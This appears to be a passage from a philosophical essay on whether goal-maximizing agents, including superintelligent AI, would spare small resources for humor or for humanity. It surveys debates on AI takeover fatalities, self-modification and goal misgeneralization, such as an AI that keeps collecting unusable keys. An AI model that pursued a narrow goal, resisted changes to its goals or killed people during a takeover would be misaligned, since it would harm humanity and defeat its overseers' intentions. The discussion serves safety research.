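An indifferent agent could make jokes by chance, but it has a huge number of other things to choose from. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, illustrates this with Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion. If Arnault spent his fortune on random things at $77 each, he would run out of money before he had done three billion of them. There are many more possible things than that, so he would be very unlikely to do any particular one.

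The agent may also have a use for the leftover matter. An agent that wants a billion cubes can never be quite certain that it has them. It might have miscounted, or some might rust or go missing, and it can use the leftover matter to make these problems a little less likely. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) describes an AI told to clean the dust from exactly one room, which might consume a large share of the world's resources by endlessly rechecking its work. The first agent would have a true surplus only if no further check could improve its chances of having a billion cubes.

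A lazier agent might stop once its expected utility was good enough. Yudkowsky doubts that a self-modifying agent would reliably stay lazy, because building a successor that never stops also produces a good enough result and may even take the least effort. His argument seems to establish that laziness gives the agent no reason to stay lazy, but it doesn't show that the agent would change. Even if the agent did give up its laziness, it would have no reason to adopt a sense of humor instead.

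### A small weight is not a small budget

Suppose Boy-Bird persuades the cube maximizer to consider giving jokes a very small weight. He can't safely assume that it would then use only a small amount of matter for jokes. The agent that counted each joke as a thousandth of a cube made no jokes when one unit of matter produced one joke. But if one unit could hold 10,000 jokes, that unit would be worth 10 points as jokes and only 1 as a cube, so the agent would turn all of its matter into jokes.

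The switch happens at 1,000 jokes per unit, with nothing spent on jokes below that level and everything spent on them above it. The table shows how much matter each agent spends on jokes at two levels of efficiency. It includes an extra agent that stops counting jokes after the first million.

| What the agent counts | Units spent if one unit makes 1 joke | Units spent if one unit makes 10,000 jokes |
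|---|---|---|
| cubes | 0 | 0 |
| cubes + 0.001 × jokes | 0 | 1 trillion |
| cubes + 0.001 × jokes, up to a million jokes | 0 | 100 |
| ln(cubes) + 0.001 × ln(jokes) | about 999 million | about 999 million |
| cubes, up to a billion cubes | anything from 0 to 999 billion | anything from 0 to 999 billion |

An unedited cube maximizer would foresee the problem if it scored edits as the realistic agent did. Suppose one unit of matter can hold 500 jokes today. At that efficiency, adding the small weight looks harmless because the successor would still make only cubes. But the successor would have a strong motive to look for more efficient ways to make jokes. If it reached 10,000 per unit, its utility would rise from one trillion to ten trillion when it switched from cubes to jokes. If the unedited agent sees even a 1 percent chance of this, the edit loses ten billion cubes in expectation, compared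 with Boy-Bird's proposed budget of 1,000.

The agent could limit how much it gives up for jokes by capping their total value in the new goal. In the third row of the table, the first million jokes are worth 1,000 points in total and further jokes are worth nothing, so the successor would never give up more than 1,000 cubes for jokes, however efficient joke-making becomes. The logarithms in the fourth row also protect against unexpected gains in efficiency. Making jokes 10,000 times more efficient adds the same amount to the agent's utility however it divides its matter, so it has no reason to change the division. But with a weight of 0.001 on jokes, the agent still uses almost a thousandth of its matter on them. The weight would have to be about a billionth to keep that share down to a billionth.

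A separate rule against spending more than 1,000 units on jokes would be less dependable. If the successor still wanted as many jokes as possible, it could edit itself to remove the rule, so the limit has to be part of what it wants.

Even a well-designed limit only reduces the number of cubes the cube maximizer would give up for something it doesn't want. At one joke per unit, it would lose no cubes under the limited goal, but only because its successor would never make a joke, which would hardly satisfy Boy-Bird.

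If the agent should add humor because it takes only a billionth of its wealth, it should also add every other goal that takes a billionth. A billion such goals, each with its own budget, would leave nothing for cubes. The agent would have to reject most of them, and it couldn't choose which to keep by their low price, because they all share it.

### The risk of a faulty edit

So far we have assumed that the edits do exactly what the agent intends, as Everitt and colleagues did in their model of self-modification. A real agent would have to consider that an edit might go wrong, and how much it could lose then has little to do with the price of jokes.

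Suppose editing in a sense of humor has a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the cube maximizer's interest in cubes. With a trillion cubes at stake, the expected loss is a million cubes, a thousand times the budget for the jokes. The expected loss would be smaller than that budget only if the chance of ruin were below one in a billion.

Salib argues that the familiar reasons for humans to fear a more capable AI also give an AI reason to avoid improving itself, since its improved successor may have different goals and be better at pursuing them. This contrasts with the usual view that a system able to make itself more capable would do so, because greater capability helps with almost any goal.

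Salib thinks an AI would find it hard to copy its goals into its successor because of goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns to pursue something that only correlated with success during training. He describes an AI that was rewarded for producing paperclips but might have come to value bending metal into the shape of a paperclip. It then trains a successor with the same reward, and the successor discovers that casting paperclips is more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor would score better on the makers' reward, but it would be using up metal for something the first AI doesn't want. The first AI couldn't simply copy its love of bending across, because a trained network's goals are spread over billions of numbers that no one yet knows how to read.

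Salib gives a real example from a computer game. Researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which required a key. In training there were always more chests than keys, so every key was worth collecting. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it couldn't use.

Exact copies would avoid the risks of retraining, but they could still become rivals. If the AI wants to maximize the metal that *it* bends, each copy will want the metal for itself. Salib also considers faster hardware. He regards it as a relatively low-risk improvement, though he thinks running much faster might also lead to new goals.

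Salib predicts that AIs will learn to recognize these dangers first, then to improve themselves, and only later to give a successor the right goals. They would therefore have a reason to wait before improving themselves. He ranks the problems in this order because each appears to require solving the one before it, plus something more. That is plausible but unproven. Salib accepts that people might keep improving AI whatever the AIs preferred, and that an AI able to give its successors the right goals could improve itself safely. Boy-Bird imagines aliens that edit themselves freely, so his aliens may have that ability.

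The risk is a stronger objection to adding humor than to becoming more capable. A cube maximizer that cared only about the average result should accept an upgrade that would double the number of cubes, even with a 40 percent chance of ending up with none. A sense of humor would produce no extra cubes, so the maximizer shouldn't accept any extra risk to gain one.

A faulty edit would also be hard to undo. In a shorter version of the paper, Salib points out that a successor with changed goals would not want to turn back into the original. The cube maximizer can't try out a sense of humor for a century and rely on its successor to remove it if things go badly, because the successor might like the result.

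### Small errors that grow

A mistake in choosing an edit can also get worse over time. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, an ideal realistic agent never makes a harmful edit. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, extended that model to agents whose choices can fall short of the best available by up to a small amount, ε (epsilon).

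As before, later steps count for less to the agent. If it loses an amount δ at step t, the loss counts today as only γᵗ⁻¹ × δ. The agent can therefore choose a successor that will do badly in the distant future and still be within ε of the best choice as it sees things now. Tětek and colleagues prove that the expected loss at step t can be as large as

ε/γᵗ⁻¹

until it reaches the maximum possible, which is 1/(1 − γ).

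For example, suppose γ is 0.9, so the agent can lose at most 10, and ε is 0.01. The possible loss grows about tenfold every 22 steps. By step 67, the agent could lose everything it might have achieved from then on. An agent that had the same error limit but could not modify itself would never fall more than 0.01 short of the best choice.

Other kinds of error don't grow this way. Tětek and colleagues also studied agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, wrong beliefs about the world or the wrong value of γ. With γ still at 0.9, a utility function that is off by at most 0.01 at each step causes a loss of at most 0.2. These agents don't choose edits that look worse to them, so they don't add new mistakes to the old ones.

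The result matters for Boy-Bird's argument because he asks the agent to overlook tiny losses, and an agent that accepts any option within ε of the best can deteriorate. A careful agent might therefore adopt a policy of refusing small losses, even when a particular loss looks harmless.

But the formula gives the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would do this badly. The growth comes from discounting the future. The agent never loses more than ε as measured by the discounted total it used at the start, so the damage matters mainly to someone who cares about later steps for their own sake. A cube maximizer that valued future cubes as much as present ones would be less exposed. Tětek and colleagues leave open whether an agent that knew about its own errors would be more reluctant to edit itself.

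### Would an AI spare humanity?

In a debate with much more at stake, people have argued over whether a superintelligent AI that took control of the solar system would leave humanity the similarly small share needed to survive.

Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* is about an AI that is completely indifferent to people. Some readers thought that such an AI would ignore Earth because there is so much more energy elsewhere. Soares answered that it could harvest both the Sun and Earth's living things, and would gain from each as long as it got out more energy than it put in. Even if it left Earth alone, people would freeze once it had surrounded the Sun with energy collectors. The AI would not give up any energy to spare people, just as the cube maximizer would not give up a single unit for jokes.

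Paul Christiano objected in a comment that even a tiny preference for human survival could lead an AI to spare humanity. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. He knew of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI wouldn't care even a bit, and he expected most minds to have messy preferences rather than one simple goal. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50 percent. But he thought the deaths were more likely to come from wars between AI systems, from weaker AIs fighting for control or from preferences that conflicted with human survival than from complete indifference.

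Soares replied that he thought an AI was moderately likely to care a little about *something like* humans. He expected it to build an improved imitation of humanity rather than keep the original, and he didn't count that as survival.

The two later argued about what Christiano called kindness, a willingness to spend some resources on helping weaker agents get what they want. Christiano reasoned that the more separate preferences a mind has, the more likely at least a trillionth of them will be kind. Soares thought there were many ways to care about weaker agents' preferences and that most would not end well for people. An AI might grant foolish wishes or try to improve people beyond recognition. Christiano found this far-fetched, because anyone trying to help creatures that hated the help would normally try something else. Soares came to think it a little more likely that an AI would keep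 existing people around but warp them.

Yudkowsky's essay on sunlight answers people who think the solar system's size would be enough to keep humanity safe. Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Arnault's $170 billion is $77.18, and Arnault won't send a stranger that amount just because he can afford it. Yudkowsky adds that he could buy a $77 cookie himself "if he wanted to", and that whether he buys it depends almost entirely on whether he wants to.

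He also points out that if an AI cared about people, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. The AI could supply that power without using any other planet.

Several readers disliked the comparison because Arnault does give to charity. Another pointed out that humanity would be asking to keep something it already has, which is easier to grant than a request for money. These are reasonable complaints about Arnault as an example, but they rely on his having ordinary human sympathies. Yudkowsky was arguing against people who expected an AI without such sympathies to spare Earth.

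Another comment under the essay argued that an AI could care about people a little, but not enough to keep them alive. Suppose an AI would pay $1 to keep a person alive. If it were rapidly taking Earth apart, that person's air, food and shelter would cost more than $1. This AI resembles the agent that valued each joke at a thousandth of a cube and never made one. Christiano's argument works best for agents with diminishing returns, or for those that can keep people alive very cheaply.

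Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the question in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, an online resource for their book. They concede that the expense would be small, but they expect the AI to preserve humans only if it cares more about that than about anything else it could do with 800 gigawatts. How strong a preference this requires depends on how much the AI values additional cubes. If each extra cube is worth as much to it as the last, it has to value human survival more than a large number of cubes. If it already has so many cubes that more hardly matter to it, a faint preference for people may be enough.

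They also think that sparing Earth would take more than giving up some sunlight. A swarm of solar collectors could leave a gap that followed Earth around, but the orbits would be awkward to arrange, and the AI would have to aim the collectors' waste heat away from the planet. Leaving Earth's matter alone would also slow the AI down while distant galaxies move out of reach.

Ryan Greenblatt gave one of the more detailed estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (autumn 2025). He thinks keeping people alive would mainly delay the AI's expansion, probably by less than a month, and that it would use up well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. Keeping people only as computer simulations might take about a trillionth. He puts the chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive at perhaps 85 percent, including cases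 where someone else compensates them for doing so.

Greenblatt sees about a 20 percent chance that a small motive would not be enough, which leaves roughly a 70 percent chance that AIs would have one and that it would suffice. An impatient AI might consider a month's delay a serious loss. AIs racing one another for territory might each lose a large share of their resources by slowing down. And an AI might have the motive but never get around to acting on it, as people and organizations often fail to do small, easy things unrelated to their main work. Even the smallest project takes some planning.

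Including deaths during the takeover, Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die if misaligned AIs take over, and he puts the chance of extinction at about 25 percent. He describes the notes as speculative and low-effort. One reader who followed the same reasoning put the chance that such an AI would care even a little at 10 to 15 percent at most. The gap between that and 85 percent suggests that people know very little about what such an AI would want.

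A small motive might also secure only a modest future. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that if AIs cared slightly about human welfare, people might well survive and live comfortably on relatively few resources, but they would have permanently lost control of the wider future.

### What Boy-Bird can take from the dispute

Greenblatt's 85 percent is his estimate of the chance that an AI would give people at least a small positive weight. Boy-Bird's aliens give humor no weight, and he hopes they will add some because doing so would take few of their resources. The estimate isn't evidence that they would, because the reasons for expecting an AI to care about people mostly concern its connection with them. People would have built and trained the AI, and it would have to deal with them, whereas the aliens may never have met a bird.

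Christiano's idea about messy minds could be more useful to him. If most minds have many faint preferences, spacefaring aliens may already slightly like something close to jokes. They would then have no missing goal to add, and whether they ever acted on that preference would depend partly on their wealth.

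## Who decides what counts as a flaw in a goal

Boy-Bird's original claim was about aliens who don't like jokes at all. He thinks their indifference is a defect, and that they would notice it if they thought for long enough. Whether they would depends on the standard they use to check their goals.

### Bad predictions and giant cheesecakes

In the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares contrast two AIs. One is overconfident and keeps mispredicting biology experiments, which nearly any agent would count as a flaw. The other wants to bake cheesecakes 300 meters tall.

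The overconfident AI can find its own flaw. Suppose the cube maximizer is 95 percent sure that each asteroid it picks contains titanium, but only 60 percent do. It sends a full mining fleet to each one, so 40 fleets in every hundred come back empty. When it compares its predictions with the results, it will want to correct the error, because it could have turned the wasted fuel and metal into cubes. It would also want to stop sending two fleets to the same asteroid by mistake.

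An AI that wants giant cheesecakes can ask what this wish leads to. It leads to giant cheesecakes, which the AI wants, so the AI finds no flaw in the wish. Yudkowsky and Soares call such a goal self-endorsing. A person may see a defect in both this AI and an overconfident one, but only the overconfident AI is likely to see a defect in itself.

An agent that judges its goal by that same goal can endorse it whether or not it is good. This is true of a wish to end all suffering and of a wish for nests of nine stones.

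Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone asking why such a clever AI stays trapped in such a silly preference. The AI could ask in return why the person stays trapped in loving their family and treasuring the day their daughter was born. The comparison explains why the AI wouldn't feel trapped. It is less exact about people, because they have many other values they can use to question even a deep attachment, while an AI that wants only cheesecakes has no other values to question that preference with.

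### What deliberation can change

David Hume drew a similar line between the two kinds of flaw in *A Treatise of Human Nature*. He argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act, and that people could call a desire unreasonable only when it rested on a false belief or led someone to choose means that wouldn't work. On Hume's view, someone who would rather see the world destroyed than get a scratched finger might horrify everyone but would not be reasoning badly.

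The cube maximizer may know that a person is in pain. If Hume is right, that knowledge won't lead it to act unless it also wants people to be free of pain, or the pain affects the supply of cubes. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong compares Hume's view to the orthogonality thesis, but he treats the thesis as narrower because it concerns only how effectively an agent achieves its goals.

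Williams (1979), in *Internal and external reasons*, gave deliberation a larger role than the search for means that Hume's picture can suggest. He started with everything that motivates an agent, including its loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and habits of judgment as well as its desires. An agent has an *internal* reason to do something if doing it would serve one of these motives. An *external* reason would apply whatever the agent's motives were. Williams later wrote that people have a reason to act only if a sound route of deliberation leads from their existing motives to the action.

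A route isn't sound if it depends on a false belief. In Williams's example, a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle of petrol contains gin. If he drank from the bottle, his belief would explain why, but Williams thinks he has no reason to drink from it. Similarly, the cube maximizer has no reason to melt down a steel ship that it thinks is titanium.

Williams didn't think of an agent's motives as fixed, because deliberation can also change what an agent wants. A person may work out how to fit two wishes into one day, or decide what would make an evening entertaining. Imagining an outcome more vividly may make them lose their desire for it or discover a new one.

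This could help Boy-Bird. Aliens who enjoy surprises and like to share their pleasures might imagine a joke in detail and find that they wanted to hear more. They would have come to value humor by a sound route from motives they already had. The cube maximizer could imagine the same joke as vividly, but the joke would appeal to none of its motives. Williams's view supports Girl-Bird only about agents that have no such route.

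Boy-Bird would probably insist that the aliens have a reason to acquire humor even if none of their own motives would lead them to it. Williams discusses a similar claim in Henry James's story of Owen Wingrave. Owen's family tell him he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. He hates everything about military life, and none of his own motives would lead him to enlist. His family would still say he had a reason to.

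Williams objects that a reason must be able to explain why someone acts on it. The family's military tradition can't by itself explain why Owen enlists, because it existed while he was refusing. Owen would have to come to see the tradition as a reason and be moved by it. If he could get there by deliberating from motives he already had, he had an internal reason from the start. Otherwise, Williams doesn't see what Owen could have deliberated from. Williams concludes that claims about external reasons are very plausibly all false.

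Kant would not have accepted this. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998), Kant held that people can know by pure reason what is right and that this knowledge gives them a reason to act. Williams doesn't prove that such reasoning is impossible, but he challenges anyone who believes in it to explain how it creates a motive.

Williams accepts an awkward consequence of his view. If someone who needs medicine doesn't care about their health, and no amount of clear thinking would make them care, they have no internal reason to take it. He adds that we seldom know that someone is like this, and usually suspect that they do want to be well at some level. We know it about the cube maximizer only because its inventors gave it a single goal, and Girl-Bird doesn't know the goals of real aliens that well.

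### Strange values without contradictions

Sharon Street developed a related view, which she calls constructivism. *Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)* (2010), a blog post on her work, explains that on this view an agent has a reason to do something if the judgment that it has one withstands scrutiny in light of its other judgments about reasons. For example, a man who believes that all pain matters equally but that he can ignore the pain of strangers has made a mistake by his own standards, because the two beliefs conflict. Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, describes the theory as an attempt to allow for such mistakes without assuming that any particular values are correct, though he disputes its supposed strengths.

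Not every strange value leads to a contradiction. In *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Street discusses "ideally coherent eccentrics," whose bizarre values would survive any amount of reflection. Philosophers have imagined a perfectly consistent Caligula who values torture, and a person whose main aim is to count blades of grass. The cube maximizer is another example, because it has only one final goal and so can have no conflict between final goals.

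The title of Street's paper refers to a thought experiment by Derek Parfit. He imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. He knows that the agony will be his and that Tuesday is only a name on the calendar. Parfit thought this preference was plainly irrational, even though it involves no factual error or contradiction.

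Street replied that the man seems less irrational if we imagine him in detail. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, a critical blog post, describes two versions that she considered. In one, his preferences change at midnight, so on Tuesday he tries to escape the operation he arranged earlier, almost as if two agents were taking turns with one body. In the other, he stays indifferent throughout Tuesday and can detach himself from pain, like a monk walking on hot coals. He may feel the pain without really suffering, which would make his choice reasonable.

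*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) objects that the detached man cares about suffering, not about the day of the week. Locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that pain had stopped bothering him. The post proposes a clearer test, in which the man must choose between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. A machine makes the Tuesday suffering feel as bad as it would on any other day, if necessary by convincing him that it *is* another day. If he chooses Wednesday, he isn't really indifferent to Tuesdays, but if he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit said.

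The test isolates the odd preference well, and many people will share the critic's reaction. But a man who chose Tuesday could still have all his facts right and no conflict among his preferences, so more facts or better logic might not change his mind, even if he deserves to be called irrational. The cube maximizer could likewise be irrational in Parfit's sense and keep making cubes.

### Being able to question a goal

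Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, doubt that an agent could be intelligent in every respect if it couldn't question its goals. They distinguish instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given goal, from general intelligence, which includes the ability to think about anything people can think about. People can reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revised ones. Even a person raised to care only about paperclips could come to question that goal. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine with much greater general intelligence couldn't do the same.

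Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with a chess computer, which could endanger the world only if it thought beyond the board, about things such as its power supply or its opponent's weaknesses. If it can think that broadly, they see no reason why it would not also consider whether chess matters. They make the same point about an imaginary Go program. They consider it arbitrary that people who worry about AI expect such a program to think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but not to think that keeping promises is better than breaking them.

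Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligent AI could think about anything people can think about. But an agent can consider a claim without having grounds to accept it. For example, an intelligent agent can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and its intelligence helps it reject the idea. To decide whether one goal is better than another, an agent also needs a criterion for "better." A paperclip maximizer's only criterion is the number of paperclips, so it will usually keep its goal, as the realistic cube maximizer does.

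Müller and Cannon's own examples fit this reply. They describe a general who gives up a battle to win the war, changing her instrumental goal because it no longer serves a larger one. They also describe an adult who lets a child win at chess because the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it. The adult already cares about the child's enjoyment. A cube maximizer would have to care about something besides cubes before it could follow the adult's example.

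Häggström makes a stronger claim than he needs. He suggests that, to an AI that cares only about winning at Go, "better" means "leading to more wins," so the statement that keeping promises is better, other things being equal, would be false from its point of view. He acknowledges that readers may see this as an unjustified assumption that values are subjective. The AI could instead use "better" as people do and agree that keeping promises is better, but still have no desire to keep them.

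Müller and Cannon must therefore also assume that reflection would give the agent some other standard, and that this standard would affect what it does. The ability to reflect isn't enough, because the agent could reflect and still judge its goals only by the number of cubes they produce. Häggström thinks it is unclear how often a superintelligent AI would reflect on its final goals, and that this may depend on its design.

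### A correct answer about what is worth wanting

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. On this view, an agent could be wrong about what is worth pursuing, much as it could be wrong about chemistry. Someone who agrees with Parfit might say that making endless titanium cubes is not worth doing, and that an intelligent enough agent would see this.

Realists can also point out that an agent capable of traveling among the stars would have to understand logic and calculus, whose truths it can discover only by thinking. If moral truths are similar, it would be odd for such a powerful mind to discover every kind of truth except those about its own purpose. On this view, the machine would only have to correct a mistake to abandon its cubes, even if it weren't kind.

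Häggström, who is skeptical of moral realism, thinks this conclusion depends on three separate claims:

1. An objectively true morality exists.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that learns it will act on it.

He calls this package the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and notes that philosophers dispute every part of it. Someone might think the first claim is 60 percent likely, the second 60 percent likely if the first is true, and the third 40 percent likely if both are true. They would then give all three claims together about a 14 percent chance, even though they think moral realism is probably right.

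Häggström imagines a Go-playing AI that works out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments. It could accept this as a fact and carry on, because it cares about Go and not about the commandments. Even if the AI learned that the commandments were the true morality, it would still need to be motivated by that knowledge to act differently.

Müller and Cannon question whether anyone can have moral insight without moral motivation. Many philosophers have thought that a person who really knows an action is right feels at least some pull toward it. If we defined "really knowing" to include that pull, the cube maximizer wouldn't really know that kindness is good. But the definition wouldn't give it a motive to be kind, and it could still predict what kind people would do and answer any question in an ethics exam.

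The realist also has to prove that moral beliefs can motivate strongly enough to outweigh an agent's other desires. Müller and Cannon quote Bostrom's remark that the orthogonality thesis can draw support from Hume's theory but doesn't presuppose it. Even if a belief that kindness is good produced some motivation on its own, an agent's desire for cubes might still outweigh it.

Evidence from people is suggestive at best. Armstrong observes that brilliant scientists have ranged from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton and the murderer Ted Kaczynski, so high intelligence may do little to determine a person's ethics. But he chose the examples himself, and even Newton was far less intelligent than the agents in this dispute. A moral realist could also reply that people haven't thought for long enough to find the right ethics.

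The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximizer couldn't recognize that another goal was worthier than its own narrow one. Häggström replied that an AI that did this would never have been a true paperclip maximizer, because its goal would have been to make paperclips only until it found something worthier. He later acknowledged that this reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable goal of making paperclips. If all three of the realist's claims are true, an intelligent enough AI couldn't keep that goal.

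Girl-Bird could turn to Armstrong, though he sets the debate about moral realism aside. He argues that anyone who thinks high intelligence rules out a particular goal must believe that no training or evolution could ever produce an efficient agent with that goal, and that a human society with huge resources and a million years would fail to design one. These are bold predictions about something as simple as wanting cubes. A realist can accept them without being refuted, but they make clearer what the realist has to defend.

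There may also be a middle position. Häggström credits Armstrong with picturing an agent's changing goals as a path through the space of all possible goals. The path could end almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but has only one endpoint if the realist's three claims are right. In the middle position, there might be a handful of endpoints, and an agent's original goals would determine which one it reaches. Some aliens might then come to value humor after long reflection, while others might settle on goals that other creatures would hate.

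### Values that come with being an agent

Christine Korsgaard, a philosopher in the Kantian tradition, tries to derive moral values from what it means to act. She argues, roughly, that when people act for a reason, they treat their goal as worth pursuing, and that it is worth pursuing only because they have chosen it on reflection. She concludes that they must value their own ability to choose, and that they can't consistently value this ability in themselves while ignoring it in everyone else.

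If this works, an agent's existing goals already commit it to caring about others, so it doesn't have to discover a moral fact and then wonder whether to care about it. The cube maximizer would then have a flaw by its own standards. The argument that it would correct a flaw because the sacrifice is small depends on this.

Alan Gewirth made a comparable argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978). Armstrong reports that Gewirth thought every agent must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being. Roughly, an agent needs freedom and well-being to achieve anything, so it must claim a right to them, and to be consistent, it must grant others the same right. Armstrong also reports that A. Kornai later proposed Gewirth's view as a starting point for work on the morality of AI.

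The cube maximizer seems able to avoid both arguments. It doesn't think that its choice makes cubes worth making. It values its ability to choose only as a means to making cubes, so it has no reason to value the same ability in a poet. It also wants to be free to work, but it can want this freedom without claiming that anyone owes it.

Korsgaard could respond that something so indifferent to its own power of choice isn't fully an agent. David Enoch answers this kind of argument by imagining a "shmagent," a being much like an agent but without whatever feature is supposed to generate the moral values. If someone tells it that it isn't a real agent, it can ask why it should want to be one. Similarly, a man who moves chess pieces with no interest in checkmate may not be playing chess, but telling him so gives him no reason to try for checkmate unless he already wanted to play chess.

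Some philosophers think Enoch's objection is weaker than it looks. Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, argues that both sides have misunderstood why agency's standards have authority. Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, argues that the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons to act even if nobody had a further reason to be an agent.

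Both defenses could succeed without changing what the cube maximizer does, because they concern the reasons that agents have, and the maximizer may be a shmagent. To predict that it will become kind, Korsgaard's supporters would have to show that only an agent in their full sense can plan for centuries, rewrite its own code and mine a solar system. They would also have to show that the maximizer would notice its commitment to others and act on it.

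### How moral motivation would affect the price

Suppose the cube maximizer discovers that kindness is objectively good. If the discovery doesn't motivate it at all, kindness still has no weight in its decisions, and Boy-Bird's argument fails even if moral realism is true.

If the discovery overrides every other motive, the agent will become kind whatever it has to sacrifice. It might give up cubes altogether. Boy-Bird would welcome that, but the agent would not be choosing kindness because it required little sacrifice, since an agent with few resources would make the same choice as one with many.

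The size of the sacrifice matters only if the agent is moved by what it learned, but not so strongly that it stops caring about cubes. For example, it might give up a billionth of its cubes to become kind but refuse to give up half. Boy-Bird's argument would work for this agent because moral insight would have given it a new preference, and satisfying that preference would take few enough cubes that the agent would accept the loss.

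Even then, Boy-Bird would have to show that morality favors the goals he has in mind. Kindness is a plausible candidate, but it is harder to believe that every intelligent being has a moral duty to enjoy jokes or keep nests of 13 stones. The true morality might even require something most people would find dreadful. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, although they don't advocate it.

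Häggström recalls a possibility that Bostrom raised in *Superintelligence* (2014). If pleasure is the only thing that matters, a perfectly moral AI might turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium," the arrangement that produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so the AI would convert them too. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which humanity kept the Milky Way and the AI turned the other hundred billion or so galaxies into hedonium.

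People may readily agree to leave the Milky Way for humanity, because it is such a small sacrifice and they already want humanity to survive. An AI that cared only about total pleasure would still count this as losing a galaxy's worth of hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

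## Agents whose own goals are uncertain, conflicting or unfinished

Girl-Bird's reply works best against an agent like the cube maximizer, which has one goal and knows exactly what it is. But her aliens might have only a vague idea of what they want, or want several things that conflict, or feel that they haven't finished becoming who they are. An agent like that could have a good reason to revise its goals, but something still has to determine which revision it makes.

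### What counts as a cube?

Even the cube maximizer's goal is less clear than it looks. Does a cube still count if one edge is a thousandth longer than the others? If eight cubes form a larger cube, does the agent have eight cubes or nine?

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) raises the same problem for an AI that wants to maximize paperclips. He asks whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometers long, or clips in a simulated world. He also asks whether something is still a paperclip if nobody could ever use it because the AI has already turned all the paper and people into clips. If a clip needs some chance of being useful, the AI is much less dangerous.

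Programmers could settle some, but not all, of these questions in advance. They couldn't just show the AI a sample clip and ask for more things like it, because they would still have to specify which similarities matter. Petersen concludes that the AI would have to learn what its final goal is.

This leads to a problem he calls Hume's dilemma. If the AI changes its idea of a paperclip for a reason, the old idea must have failed to meet some further standard, and that standard was the AI's real final goal all along. If it changes the idea for no reason, the change is arbitrary and the AI hasn't learned anything. Either way, it seems that no agent can learn a final goal.

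Petersen's solution is specificationism, the view that people can reason about their final goals by making overly abstract ones more specific. Scrooge, the miser in *A Christmas Carol*, may have wanted to be happy all along and only later worked out what that involved. Petersen suggests that an AI could specify its goal by seeking coherence, the best overall fit among its beliefs and goals. If its goal both requires and forbids paperclips under 20 nanometers, it has to give something up. If it learns that a material doesn't exist, it should stop wanting to make paperclips from that material. He thinks coherence is definite enough to guide this reasoning but too formal to count as a goal itself.

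This is a good account of how an agent could clarify a goal, but it helps Boy-Bird little. Coherence might settle whether a lopsided cube counts, but making the idea of a titanium cube more coherent won't turn it into a joke. Petersen (2020) himself says in *Machines learning values* that an agent can't seek coherence for its own sake. It has to satisfy "imperatives already in place", such as a desire for food or for images of paperclips.

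### From coherence to ethics

In the earlier paper, Petersen argues that the search for coherence would probably make the paperclip AI ethical. He starts from the idea that a coherent plan depends on the cooperation of the AI's future selves. But software can copy and split itself so easily that there may be no fact about which later program is the same agent. Bostrom suggested that it might be better to tell such agents apart by their values, as "teleological threads" that run through many bodies and copies.

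Petersen extends the thread backward to the AI's human designers. The AI can see that they aimed it at their goals, just as it aims its successors at its own. To learn what its goal is, it would therefore look at what they intended, which was presumably to make clips that people could use. The designer might instead have been a mad scientist who wanted to bury a former boss in paperclips, but her goals would also belong to longer threads. Petersen thinks the AI would find no sharp line between her goals and anyone else's, so it would end up looking for coherence among everyone's goals. He considers that plausibly the same thing as ethical reasoning.

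The backward step seems the weakest. The AI has a reason to pass its goal on to its successors, because they will then make more paperclips, but it has no similar reason to serve its predecessors' goals. Suppose an agent wanted cakes until last week and now wants cubes. It should try to stop its future self from going back to cakes, but it has no reason to bake cakes today just because it wanted them last week.

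People don't generally adopt the goals of whatever made them, either. In the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, yet people would rather love a few children than spend all their time in sperm or egg donor clinics. Petersen could reply that evolution never intended anything, so it isn't part of the thread. But a woman whose parents raised her to run the family shop can know exactly what they intended and still become a geologist.

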